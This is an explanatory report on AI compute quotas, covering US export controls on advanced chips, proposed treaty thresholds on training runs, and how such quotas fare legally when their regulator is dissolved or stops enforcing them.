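# What happens to compute quotas when the regulator that set them is dissolved or restructured

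## Compute quotas and the bodies that set them

A compute quota is a fixed amount of computing power that a country, company or laboratory may buy, hold or use under a rule or agreement. "Compute" means both the processing used to train and run AI systems and the specialised chips that do it. A national or international coordinating regulator sets the quotas, counts use against them and acts when a holder exceeds its quota.

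A government may close the regulator that set a compute quota, merge it into another department, or keep it open but tell it to stop enforcing its own rules. The quota then lasts only if something else supports it, such as a statute, a number that everyone remembers, or a supplier who still refuses to ship. This problem is easy to put off. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for verifying and enforcing international AI agreements, but left the question of who would run the controls to later work.

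### Why anyone can ration compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for governing AI through compute because chips are physical objects, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and one person's use of them takes nothing away from another's. The paper names four properties of compute that help a regulator. Outsiders can detect large-scale training because it needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. A seller can withhold a chip much more easily than an algorithm. Anyone can measure and report how much processing a chip does. A handful of firms control the supply of chips.

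TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that frontier AI chips need, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. A regulator with power over these few firms can count new chips as they leave the factory.

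Chips are harder to track once they have been sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. But Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible sites, gives the location of just 15% of the chips. Satellite images reliably reveal a site with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips (10,000 "H100-equivalents"), but smaller data centres start to look like other commercial buildings. A regulator can therefore count mainly the compute of those who buy in bulk and through official channels.

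Sastry and colleagues also listed reasons why rationing might fail. Some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and a tight limit gives people a motive to smuggle chips or to build a separate supply. Better algorithms get more out of the same hardware, so a quota can become outdated even while its regulator is working normally.

### FLOP, TPP and one conversion

Compute rules use two units, both based on the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Limits on training runs use the total FLOP in a run, which measures its size, while limits on hardware use FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures how fast the hardware works.

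US export controls have their own measure of speed, total processing performance or TPP. It is the number of operations that a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The multiplication puts chips that do many operations on short numbers on the same scale as chips that do fewer on long ones. An H100 does roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so:

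1,000 × 16 = 16,000 TPP

In November 2026 the United States began requiring a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that gives certain foreign companies, including Chinese ones, access to more than 12 million TPP. At 16,000 TPP per H100, the threshold equals 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch, and applies it to both the H100 and the newer H200.

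The two chips count the same because TPP doesn't measure memory, even though the H200's memory is faster, which matters a good deal for running large models. The January 2026 US rule on chip sales to China sets ceilings on both TPP (21,000 per chip) and memory bandwidth (6,500 gigabytes per second).

### Quotas on chips

A quota can limit the chips that someone buys or holds. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, normally presumes that it will deny licenses to export advanced AI chips to China. Its January rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), allows case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable chips if the exporter meets several conditions, including a volume limit. The exporter must show that the combined total processing performance (TPP) of the chips it sends to China and Macau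 will be no more than 50% of the combined TPP of the same product that it has shipped to customers in the United States, counting from the first US sale to the date of the application.

This makes the quota a ratio. A company that has sold a million of the chips in the US may send up to 500,000 to China, and every two further US sales allow one more. An exporter that cannot show it meets the ratio again faces a presumption of refusal, which in practice is much the same as a ban.

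Within this ceiling, individual licences allot chips to particular buyers. By 11 May 2026 the Bureau had approved 879,868 chips across 21 applications, against requests for more than 3.4 million, according to a congressional report described in the Associated Press' *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, had earlier reported allowances of up to 100,000 per company, so either Tencent's total combines several allowances or that figure was too low.

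The 50% limit is very probably still in force. A spokesperson for the Bureau told the Associated Press on 20 November 2026 that its H200 licensing is based on the January rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November rule, lists four main changes, none of them to the volume limit. The limit may not be constraining anyone for now, because Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China despite the approvals. About 600,000 of them were in Hong Kong in November, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting relayed in the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

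### Quotas on training runs

Other rules would limit the size of a training run, whoever owns the chips. The strictest detailed version is a November 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need official approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The treaty would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

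At half their top speed, 16 H100s would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so a group below the chip limit could hardly reach the banned size just by running its chips for longer. It could reach 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, though, so the monitored band is much easier to enter undetected. The American remote-access threshold is 750 H100s, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare this draft with three other proposals from 2025, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and by Anthony Aguirre.

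| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Licence or monitoring for runs above | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of an existing model) | 10^22 FLOP | monitoring above 16 H100s |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
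| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

The loosest ban sets its threshold a thousand times higher than the strictest. Scher and colleagues deliberately set a low cap because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. Their cap is below the compute used to train some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model they put at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They also want the parties to be able to change the thresholds once the agreement is running, which requires a working institution. As algorithms improve, developers can reach a given capability with less compute, so Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the threshold has to come down over time. If nobody is left to lower it, an unchanged cap will allow more capable models every year.

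A cap of this kind applies the same limit to each run rather than dividing a total among holders, so a laboratory could do many runs just below it. A ban above 10^24 FLOP can therefore continue in a fairly simple form without its regulator, but an official must still approve runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

### Quotas of hours on a shared machine

Most researchers under a compute quota have an allowance of time on a large machine that someone else owns. For example, a national supercomputing centre might award a university group 100,000 chip-hours for the year, which the group could use as 100 chips for 1,000 hours or 1,000 chips for 100 hours. The centre's scheduling software deducts each job from the balance and stops the group's jobs when the balance reaches zero. The machine's operator therefore controls the quota directly, without inspectors or customs officers.

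The American rule of November 2026 comes close to this kind of quota because it also covers compute used remotely. But it counts the capacity available to the customer, regardless of hours used, and crossing the threshold triggers a licence requirement rather than an automatic stop. The rule can also apply to chips that left the United States long ago. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need authorisation for chips it has already installed if it begins to use them for restricted customers.

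As of December 2026, no joint international compute quota appears to be in force. The treaty thresholds above are all proposals, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not yet exist. Today's binding quotas come from single governments or the owners of machines. Evidence about what happens when an international compute regulator disappears must therefore come from national rules and other fields.

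### Five ways for a regulator to end

"The regulator is gone" can describe quite different situations.

1. The regulator closes and a successor takes over some or all of its work. Research computing has seen this when one programme ends and another inherits its users.
2. The regulator closes and nobody takes over. Holders may still have their quotas on paper, but no office can renew, adjust or check them.
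3. The government reorganises the regulator, or moves the real decisions elsewhere. There was a mild case in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the drafting of the new rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Bureau still exists and the rule went out in its name, but other people held the pen.
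4. The regulator still exists and announces that it will not apply its own rule. This was the fate of the US country allocations for AI chips, which the Bureau issued in January 2025 and disowned that May. More than a year later, Miller & Chevalier (2026), a law firm, noted that the Bureau had still not formally removed the rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. The removal came in November 2026.
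5. A key member leaves. The treaty of Scher and colleagues would begin with an Executive Council of two, the United States and China. If either walked out, the inspectors and the text might remain, with little left for them to govern. By the same authors' estimate, an American pause without China would buy only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

These can overlap, and the most formal ending is not always the most disruptive. Everyone can see when a regulator has closed, but non-enforcement leaves people unsure whether a rule will be applied, because officials who have chosen not to apply it can change their minds. Morrison Foerster describe a lack of clarity after May 2025 about which parts of the American rule were still valid.

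### The six parts of a quota

A compute quota has at least six parts, and any of them can fail while the others survive. The H200 limit illustrates these parts.

Legal force is the duty to comply. The January rule rests on a 2018 statute, the Export Control Reform Act, so the duty remains even if an official loses interest in it. The number is the amount the duty refers to. For the H200, it is a ratio that somebody has to recalculate as US sales grow. The treaty drafts use fixed figures, which need no recalculation but go out of date. The country allocations kept their legal force and their numbers for a year and a half without any enforcement.

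Neither is of much use without a register of who holds which quota and how much of it they have used. Here the exporter supplies the shipment figures and the Bureau keeps the licence files. If the Bureau closed, Nvidia would still have its own sales records, but a rival or a foreign government would have no particular reason to believe them.

The incentive is whatever makes a holder comply, whether fear of a penalty, commercial interest or the expectation that others will comply. It need not come from the regulator. Nvidia sold less to China than its licences allowed because it decided to stop shipping, and it has not publicly explained why. Physical control is the power to stop the chips or the computation directly. Under the January rule, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of every shipment before export, which gives the government a chance to hold the goods.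 China can also hold goods at its border with Hong Kong.

Succession, the last of the six, is any arrangement for someone else to take over the regulator's tasks. The January rule has one for its testing laboratories. If the Bureau revokes a laboratory's qualification, every exporter that works with that laboratory loses access to case-by-case review until the exporter names a qualified replacement. Engineers call this design fail-closed because permission stops when the authority behind the control disappears, whereas in a fail-open design it would continue. The rule has no such provision for the loss of the Bureau.

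## The US country allocations for AI chips, 2025 to 2026

In January 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave most countries a quota of American AI chips through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later, under President Trump, the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it left the text in the regulations for another eighteen months. This is the closest real case to a set of national compute quotas losing its regulator, although the Bureau survived and only changed its policy.

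### How the allocations worked

The rule extended the licence requirement for advanced AI chips to every country. The Bureau treated applications differently depending on which of three groups the buyer belonged to. The top group was 18 close allies, according to Mondaq's legal briefing *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The bottom group was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, which the regulations call Country Group D:5. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 of them, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The country allocations applied to the middle group, which contained every other country.

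Each middle-group country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains how this number entered the licensing process. The Bureau would presume that it should approve an application until the country had used up its allocation, and presume that it should refuse afterwards. (Allies always had the presumption of approval, and embargoed countries always had the presumption of refusal.) At 16,000 TPP per H100, the allocation comes to:

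790,000,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 49,400 H100s

The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounds the limit for each country to 50,000 advanced GPUs. A government could double its country's allocation by signing an arrangement that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy. Otherwise the limit was the same for every country it covered, so India's was no larger than Luxembourg's. Because the limit was measured in total processing performance (TPP), a country that bought chips faster than the H100 would have been entitled to fewer of them.

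An exemption for small orders was one of two features that made the allocations much looser than they look. Under License Exception Low Processing Performance, an exporter could ship up to 26.9 million TPP, or about 1,700 H100s, in a calendar year without a licence. The Bureau planned to publish the TPP it had licensed for each country, but that figure would not have included exempt orders.

The other was a set of allocations for data-centre operators that passed the Bureau's security checks. These "validated end users" had to meet requirements on ownership, cybersecurity, supply chains and staff, including FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud security. Companies from the allied countries could apply for a universal authorisation. Companies from anywhere except Macau and the embargoed countries could apply for a national one, which gave them an allocation in a particular host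 country.

The Bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company that starts without validated status. Each chip it buys under an ordinary licence counts against the host country's allocation. Once the company gets a national authorisation, it has its own allocation there, and its purchases no longer count against the country's. TecEx, a trade-compliance company, puts this allocation at up to 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years for each company with national status. One validated company could therefore have bought more than six times as many chips as all the ordinary buyers in its host country combined.

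The country allocation was a quota for larger buyers who hadn't passed the Bureau's checks, and it did not cap the total compute in a country. Part of its purpose was presumably to push those buyers to apply. This matters for anyone using the case as a model for an international agreement, where the number would normally be meant to limit the total.

The Bureau tracked allocations on a public web page, the Country Allocation Dashboard, which listed each country's allocation and the TPP licensed to it since 1 January 2025. The Bureau promised regular updates, but the page lists its last update as 15 January 2025, the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register. The Bureau also declined to set allocations for years after 2027, because it said security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were changing too quickly. The system would therefore have needed a working regulator to set new allocations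 by the end of 2027, even without any disruption.

### The regulator disowns its rule

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. The Bureau justified the delay by citing the Export Control Reform Act, under which rules should be "transparent, predictable, and timely". Companies needed time to study the rule and comment on it. The delay also gave the incoming administration nearly four months to cancel the quotas before exporters had to comply with them.

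Two or three days before the deadline, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) dates the announcement to 12 May, and Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) to 13 May. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who headed the Bureau, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The Bureau said it would publish a formal rescission and issue a replacement later. American allies and AI companies had objected to the original rule. According to Wiley Rein, they feared it would weaken US competitiveness and hold back innovation.

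No country therefore ever had to stay within its allocation of 790 million TPP, and the Bureau never had to refuse a shipment because a country had reached its limit. The case provides no evidence about whether governments or companies would keep to a compute quota after its regulator had gone, but it does test whether people still know what the law is when a regulator disowns a rule without repealing it.

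The formal rescission took a long time. The government's regulatory agenda soon carried an entry titled "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which the Federal Register's record of the rule (2025) links to. But Hawkins (2026), in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, reported for Bloomberg that the Bureau had twice drafted a new framework but put neither version into force. A Fudan University analysis describes a chip rule that Bloomberg reported on 5 March 2026 and the Bureau then withdrew.

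Meanwhile, the eCFR's *Regional stability* (2026), the government's online copy of the relevant section, still contained the worldwide licence requirement on 8 June 2026, along with the rule's licence requirement for the weights of certain AI models. Lawyers had to explain both the text and the announcement. Covington told its clients in *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), a note on the January 2026 rule for H200 sales to China, that advanced chips "remain subject to a worldwide license requirement", and in the next sentence that the administration had stopped enforcing it.

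If the Bureau had closed in May 2025 instead of announcing that nobody needed to apply for a licence, the rule as written would have blocked large orders from middle-group buyers, because each one needed a licence and a closed office cannot issue any. The country would have had an allocation of nearly 50,000 H100s and no lawful way to use it, apart from small orders and other exemptions. A quota that works through licences is therefore fail-closed (exports stop) when the licensing office disappears, but fail-open (exports continue without a limit) when the office stays and waives the requirement.

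### An older requirement inside the new rule

It was unclear whether the May 2025 announcement had restored the rules that applied before January, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved an older requirement into its new structure. Most people had expected the earlier rules to return.

In November 2023 the Bureau had begun to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company, wherever it was located, if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters were in China, another embargoed country or Macau. Without this requirement, a Chinese company could have bought the chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia. The requirement was in section 744.23 of the export regulations, which deals with who the buyer is.

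The AI Diffusion Rule moved the licence requirement for sales of the most powerful class of chips to Chinese subsidiaries into section 742.6, which deals with where chips are going, and made it part of the new worldwide licence requirement. This was reasonable drafting in January 2025, because a rule that required a licence for every export to every country had little need for a separate sentence about Chinese subsidiaries. But in May the Bureau stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, which now included the duty to get a licence for those sales.

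Exporters could read the situation in two ways. On the permissive reading, the licence requirement survived only in a paragraph that the Bureau had said it would not enforce, so a server maker could sell to Alibaba's Malaysian subsidiary without a licence. On the strict reading, the Bureau had given up only the requirements that the AI Diffusion Rule added, and the 2023 requirement still applied.

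The legal briefing on Mondaq gives the strict reading some contemporary support. It noted that the Bureau had not announced any change to its older chip controls, and its examples of these included the licence requirement for companies anywhere in the world with a parent in China. Under the permissive reading, a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a licence for weaker chips but not for stronger ones, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved the requirement only for the strongest class of chips and left a slightly weaker class in section 744.23. It's hard to believe that anyone at the Bureau wanted this. But exporters have to follow what a regulator announces, and by Hawkins' account the Bureau said nothing on the point. Firms generally understood that the controls on 45 countries, in place since 2023, would continue for all customers there, but nobody had told them whether Chinese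 customers in the rest of the world still needed a licence.

The same announcement may have opened a gap in the controls on chip factories. Under the foundry due diligence rule, a chip manufacturer such as TSMC must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs to the most tightly controlled class unless it can show otherwise, for example because the Bureau has approved the chip's designer. The rule is meant to prevent a repeat of a 2024 case in which TSMC made millions of processors for a customer that passed them to Huawei.

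The presumption matters only if chips in that class need a licence, and for much of the world that requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, told Hawkins that the Bureau had arguably nullified the foundry rule in this way without rescinding any of it. The Bureau denied that there was a gap. In April 2026 it had amended the foundry rule, and its notice in the Federal Register (2026) still cited the worldwide licence requirement. The Bureau was therefore relying on that requirement for some purposes while declining to enforce it for others, and companies could not tell from the text when it would be enforced.

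### The guidance of 31 May 2026

These questions became public after a year, when an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" began to circulate in the US government on 29 May 2026. Hawkins reports that people outside the administration wrote it. They argued that the two gaps together left the United States with effectively no restrictions on Chinese companies' access to the best AI chips. They also claimed that the Bureau had confirmed this to one company in a written advisory opinion that spring, but gave no evidence.

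Two days later, the Bureau published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) in response to recent questions from companies. The Bureau confirmed that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies outside the countries under older controls, reasoning that this requirement predated the AI Diffusion Rule. Its policy of not enforcing the worldwide licence requirement therefore did not cover chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country or Macau.

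A spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance clarified requirements "in place since 2023", which would mean there had never been a gap. An official told Hawkins that anyone who had shipped chips to Chinese firms without a licence, even before that Sunday, had broken the law.

Other officials disagreed. According to Hawkins, some people in the administration and some export-control practitioners outside it said privately that the licence requirement had not been in effect until the Bureau announced its position. In their view, the Bureau had made the sales legal in May 2025 and illegal again on 31 May 2026. The Bureau's official called the memo's claim about an advisory opinion false. But when Hawkins asked whether the Bureau had confirmed the gap in any other written communication, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

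Outside observers were also divided. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) treats the guidance as resolving an ambiguity and says that the 2023 requirement "remains in full force". FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says the episode publicly revealed an enforcement gap. It notes that the Bureau had announced no new means of enforcement, such as requiring chipmakers to check that their products were not reaching Chinese subsidiaries abroad.

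The guidance settled the matter in practice for sales after 31 May 2026, but it is much weaker evidence about the preceding year. It shows how the Bureau read its own announcement after the question had become a political problem. Exporters needed to know that reading in May 2025, when the Bureau could have made it clear by adding one sentence to the announcement.

The Bureau also gave relief to data centres that held the chips, but not to the companies that had exported them. Data centres operating in good faith could keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice", and Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement for Exports* takes this to include chips that had arrived without a valid licence. This was a real concession because General Prohibition 10, as Wiley Rein explain, bars people from many kinds of dealings with goods they know were exported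 in breach of the rules. The guidance only directed exporters to the procedure for reporting their own violations. A company that had trusted the permissive reading had to decide whether to report itself for something that some officials thought was legal at the time.

Nobody has established how many chips moved through the gap. Quartz, citing Reuters, reports that one source in the chip supply chain put the number in the hundreds of thousands. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, wrote that Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way "very likely at scale", according to Reuters' *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*. An Nvidia spokesperson told Hawkins that the company's partners had always acted as though the gap did not exist. Hawkins wrote that it was unclear whether any such sales took place.

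One unnamed source is weak evidence, and Nvidia had an obvious interest in denying the sales. Two facts suggest that the gap was narrower than the memo warned. Nvidia and its competitor AMD were subject to separate controls on sales to Chinese customers anywhere, so the permissive reading could help only the companies that build their chips into servers. That is still a large gap, since most customers buy the chips in servers. Some firms also kept applying for licences, including for shipments of advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia. They followed a requirement that may not have been in effect, probably because a mistake would have been expensive.

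### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau finally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which it filed on 16 November 2026 and put into effect on 19 November. The new rule also contains other provisions.

It removed the worldwide licence requirement, and with it the basis for the country allocations. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also removed the exemptions for allied countries and for small orders, the validated data-centre programme, and the controls on model weights.

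The Bureau restored the older licence requirements for the countries it had restricted before 2025. As Morrison Foerster point out, it also kept two parts of the AI Diffusion Rule. One is an exemption for certain exports connected with chip manufacturing. The other is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Without that scope, the United States would have much less control over chips from Taiwan.

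The Bureau's additions go further than the parts of the old rule it kept. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the Bureau thinks there is a high risk that buyers there will pass them on to China. Buyers with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also list a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Secretary of Commerce can add further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

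The new rule also sets the 12 million TPP threshold for remote access by Chinese and certain other foreign companies. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) compares this with the old exemption for small orders, which was more than twice as large. The comparison shows how low the new threshold is, but the old exemption limited how much a buyer could import without a licence, while the new threshold applies to the computing power certain customers can use remotely, whoever owns the chips.

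The table shows how these changes affected the rules for sending the most powerful chips to Malaysia, first for a locally owned company and then for the subsidiary of a Chinese one.

| Period | Malaysian-owned company | Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to January 2025 | no licence | licence |
| The AI Diffusion Rule as written, had the Bureau enforced it from 15 May 2025 | licence for large orders; presumption of approval until Malaysia reached 790 million TPP | licence; presumption of refusal |
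| May 2025 to 31 May 2026 | licence on paper, no enforcement | disputed: the Bureau says licence, some officials say none |
| 31 May to 19 November 2026 | licence on paper, no enforcement | licence |
| From 19 November 2026 | licence | licence |

Malaysia never had a working quota. Malaysian companies at first needed no licence, then needed one under a rule that was not enforced, and finally needed one in practice. The legal summaries of the November rule describe no new national total to replace the 790 million TPP. A company planning a large data centre in January 2025 could look up the country's allocation, but one planning in late 2026 has to apply for a licence and wait for a decision.

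The Bureau says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work on the new rule and drafted it. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule at all. The Bureau still has to grant the licences and answer questions about the rule, but its past statements are now a less reliable guide to what it will do next.

The 2023 requirement covered exports "for an entity" headquartered in China, which the industry had generally taken to mean an entity buying the chips. In the preamble to the November rule, the Bureau said the phrase had always covered more. Holland & Knight report that it included exports to a data centre where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power. This gave companies that had rented out computing power to Chinese customers a reason to worry, and the Bureau advised anyone in violation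 to report themselves. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks this as the discovery of a prohibition that had gone unnoticed since 2023.

This was the second time in six months that the Bureau had told companies how an old rule should always have been read. The May guidance had a plausible basis in the history of the text. The November claim is harder to defend, because the Bureau had earlier advised, in guidance WilmerHale describe as widely cited, that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the customer. Data centres already providing "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies now have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale note that the rule does not define "significant" for this purpose or identify the prohibition that such a licence would lift.

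The Bureau may also lack the power to regulate remote access in this way. It had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it that power explicitly, apparently because it thought the existing statute fell short. Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale concludes that it is unclear whether the Bureau has statutory authority for every part of the new rule.

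## Whether the legal duty survives

In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security still existed and could tell companies which licence requirement it had meant to keep. If a regulator closes, judges or a legislature have to settle such questions, including whether a quota holder must still stay within its limit and whether it still owns the unused part of its share. The answers to those two questions may well differ. Courts have been quite willing to uphold a duty after its regulator has gone, but when Ontario cancelled its carbon market in 2018, a trader with about $30 million of newly bought allowances got nothing back.

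### A closed regulator and a terminated treaty

An international compute quota would rest on a treaty, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980) sets the general rules for how treaties end. Under Article 70, the end of a treaty releases its parties from any further duty to perform it, but leaves in place the rights, duties and legal situations "created through the execution of the treaty prior to its termination". The parties can agree to different terms, either in the treaty or later.

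Suppose two countries agree to train no model above 10^24 FLOP, and one of them breaks the limit in March. If the treaty ends in June, both may train larger models from then on, but the country that broke the limit is still responsible for the March breach. Similarly, a country that withdraws from a treaty with many members is no longer bound by it once the withdrawal takes effect, but remains responsible for earlier breaches.

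Article 70 gives companies limited protection because it covers the rights and duties "of the parties", and the parties to a treaty like this would be states. A laboratory's quota, and its duty to respect it, come from the national law that its government passed to carry out the treaty. If the treaty ends but that law remains in force, the laboratory must still comply.

Article 70 also applies only once a treaty has ended, and closing a regulator doesn't by itself end the treaty that created it. A government that wanted to escape its quota would need a ground for leaving the treaty. The treaty might provide one, and if it doesn't, the Vienna Convention has two that might apply.

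Article 61 covers treaties that have become impossible to perform because an indispensable object has permanently disappeared. A government could argue that the regulator was such an object, at least for training runs that need an official's approval. The argument doesn't work for a plain ban, because a country can refrain from training a model without a regulator. If the regulator might reopen, the impossibility is temporary and the government may only suspend the treaty. It can't rely on the article if its own breach caused the impossibility, for example by withholding money it owed the regulator.

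Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. The old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of the obligations that remain. A government could fairly say that it accepted its quota only because inspectors were checking its rival's. But a government limited to 10^24 FLOP has the same obligation without inspectors, even though it runs a greater risk that its rival is cheating. If the treaty has a clause about the regulator's closure, the government's case is weaker still, because the parties must have foreseen the closure.

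A government that relies on either article also has to notify the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, wait at least three months. If another party objects, they must seek a peaceful settlement. If they haven't reached one after a year, any of them can start conciliation, which produces only non-binding recommendations. The country's duties continue in the meantime, but this may matter little in practice, because even a country with only 750 H100s could finish a banned training run well before the notice period ended.

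Under Article 72, parties to a suspended treaty may stop performing it, but they must refrain from acts that tend to obstruct its resumption. A country that bought hundreds of thousands of chips during the suspension would arguably be breaking that rule, because a quota is much harder to restore once its holders are far above it.

The United States signed the convention in 1970 but has never ratified it. It accepts much of the convention as customary law, so American lawyers would probably still base their arguments on these rules.

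### South West Africa after the League of Nations

In 1950 the International Court of Justice had to decide what a country owed after its international supervisor had dissolved. South Africa had governed South West Africa, a former German colony that is now Namibia, since the First World War, under a mandate whose terms the Council of the League of Nations had confirmed in December 1920. The mandate gave South Africa wide powers over the territory. In return, South Africa had to fulfil a list of duties to the inhabitants and send annual reports to the Council, which supervised it.

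The League dissolved in 1946. South Africa later argued that the mandate had therefore lapsed, and the United Nations General Assembly asked the Court for an advisory opinion.

In *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950), the International Court of Justice rejected South Africa's argument that its mandate over the territory had ended with the League of Nations, as an agent's job ends when the client dies. In the Court's view, the League had never been South Africa's client and had only taken on a task of supervision. The Court also pointed out that South Africa's authority over the territory came from the same mandate. If the mandate had lapsed, so had that authority, and South Africa could not keep the rights while denying the obligations.

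The Court then distinguished South Africa's duties to the inhabitants from its duties to the supervisor. The mandate required South Africa to promote the inhabitants' welfare and respect their freedom of worship, and it restricted forced labour, the arms trade and the sale of spirits. South Africa could fulfil these duties whether or not the League existed, so they could not end "merely because this supervisory organ ceased to exist".

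The duty to report was more difficult. The judges admitted that nobody had expressly transferred the League's supervision of such territories to the United Nations, and that the United Nations had not expressly taken it on. They still found that South Africa had to report to the General Assembly. The founders of the mandate system had thought that no country would carry out a mandate properly without outside supervision, and that was as true in 1950 as in 1920. The United Nations had a body that did similar work. The UN Charter also preserved the rights of peoples under a mandate, and the judges thought those rights would have no effective protection if South Africa reported to no one. But they said the General Assembly's supervision should not go further than the League's had.

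South Africa had also weakened its own case in April 1946, when its representative told the League's Assembly that dissolving the League would in no way diminish South Africa's obligations. The Court treated such statements as strong but not conclusive evidence, because a country was acknowledging its own duties. Governments tend to give similar assurances when an international body closes. If a member of a compute treaty promised to keep to its limit after the regulator had gone, it would find it hard to argue later that the limit had lapsed.

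The judges agreed unanimously that the territory was still under the mandate. They voted twelve to two that South Africa's obligations continued and that the United Nations would supervise them. According to the American Society of International Law's reprint, *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950), the two dissenters, Arnold McNair and John Read, objected only to supervision by the United Nations and the duty to report to it. Their objection matters for compute quotas because it shows that a limit can survive on its own terms but still need a new supervisor. Finding one was the harder part of the 1950 ruling and took some invention, because no text named a replacement.

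The closest vote, eight to six, was on whether South Africa had to move the territory into the United Nations' newer trusteeship system. The majority thought it did not, because trusteeship required an agreement, which a country may refuse to sign. Vice-President Guerrero objected that this made part of the Charter meaningless. By the majority's reasoning, a country still bound by its old duties does not have to accept a successor body's improved version of them.

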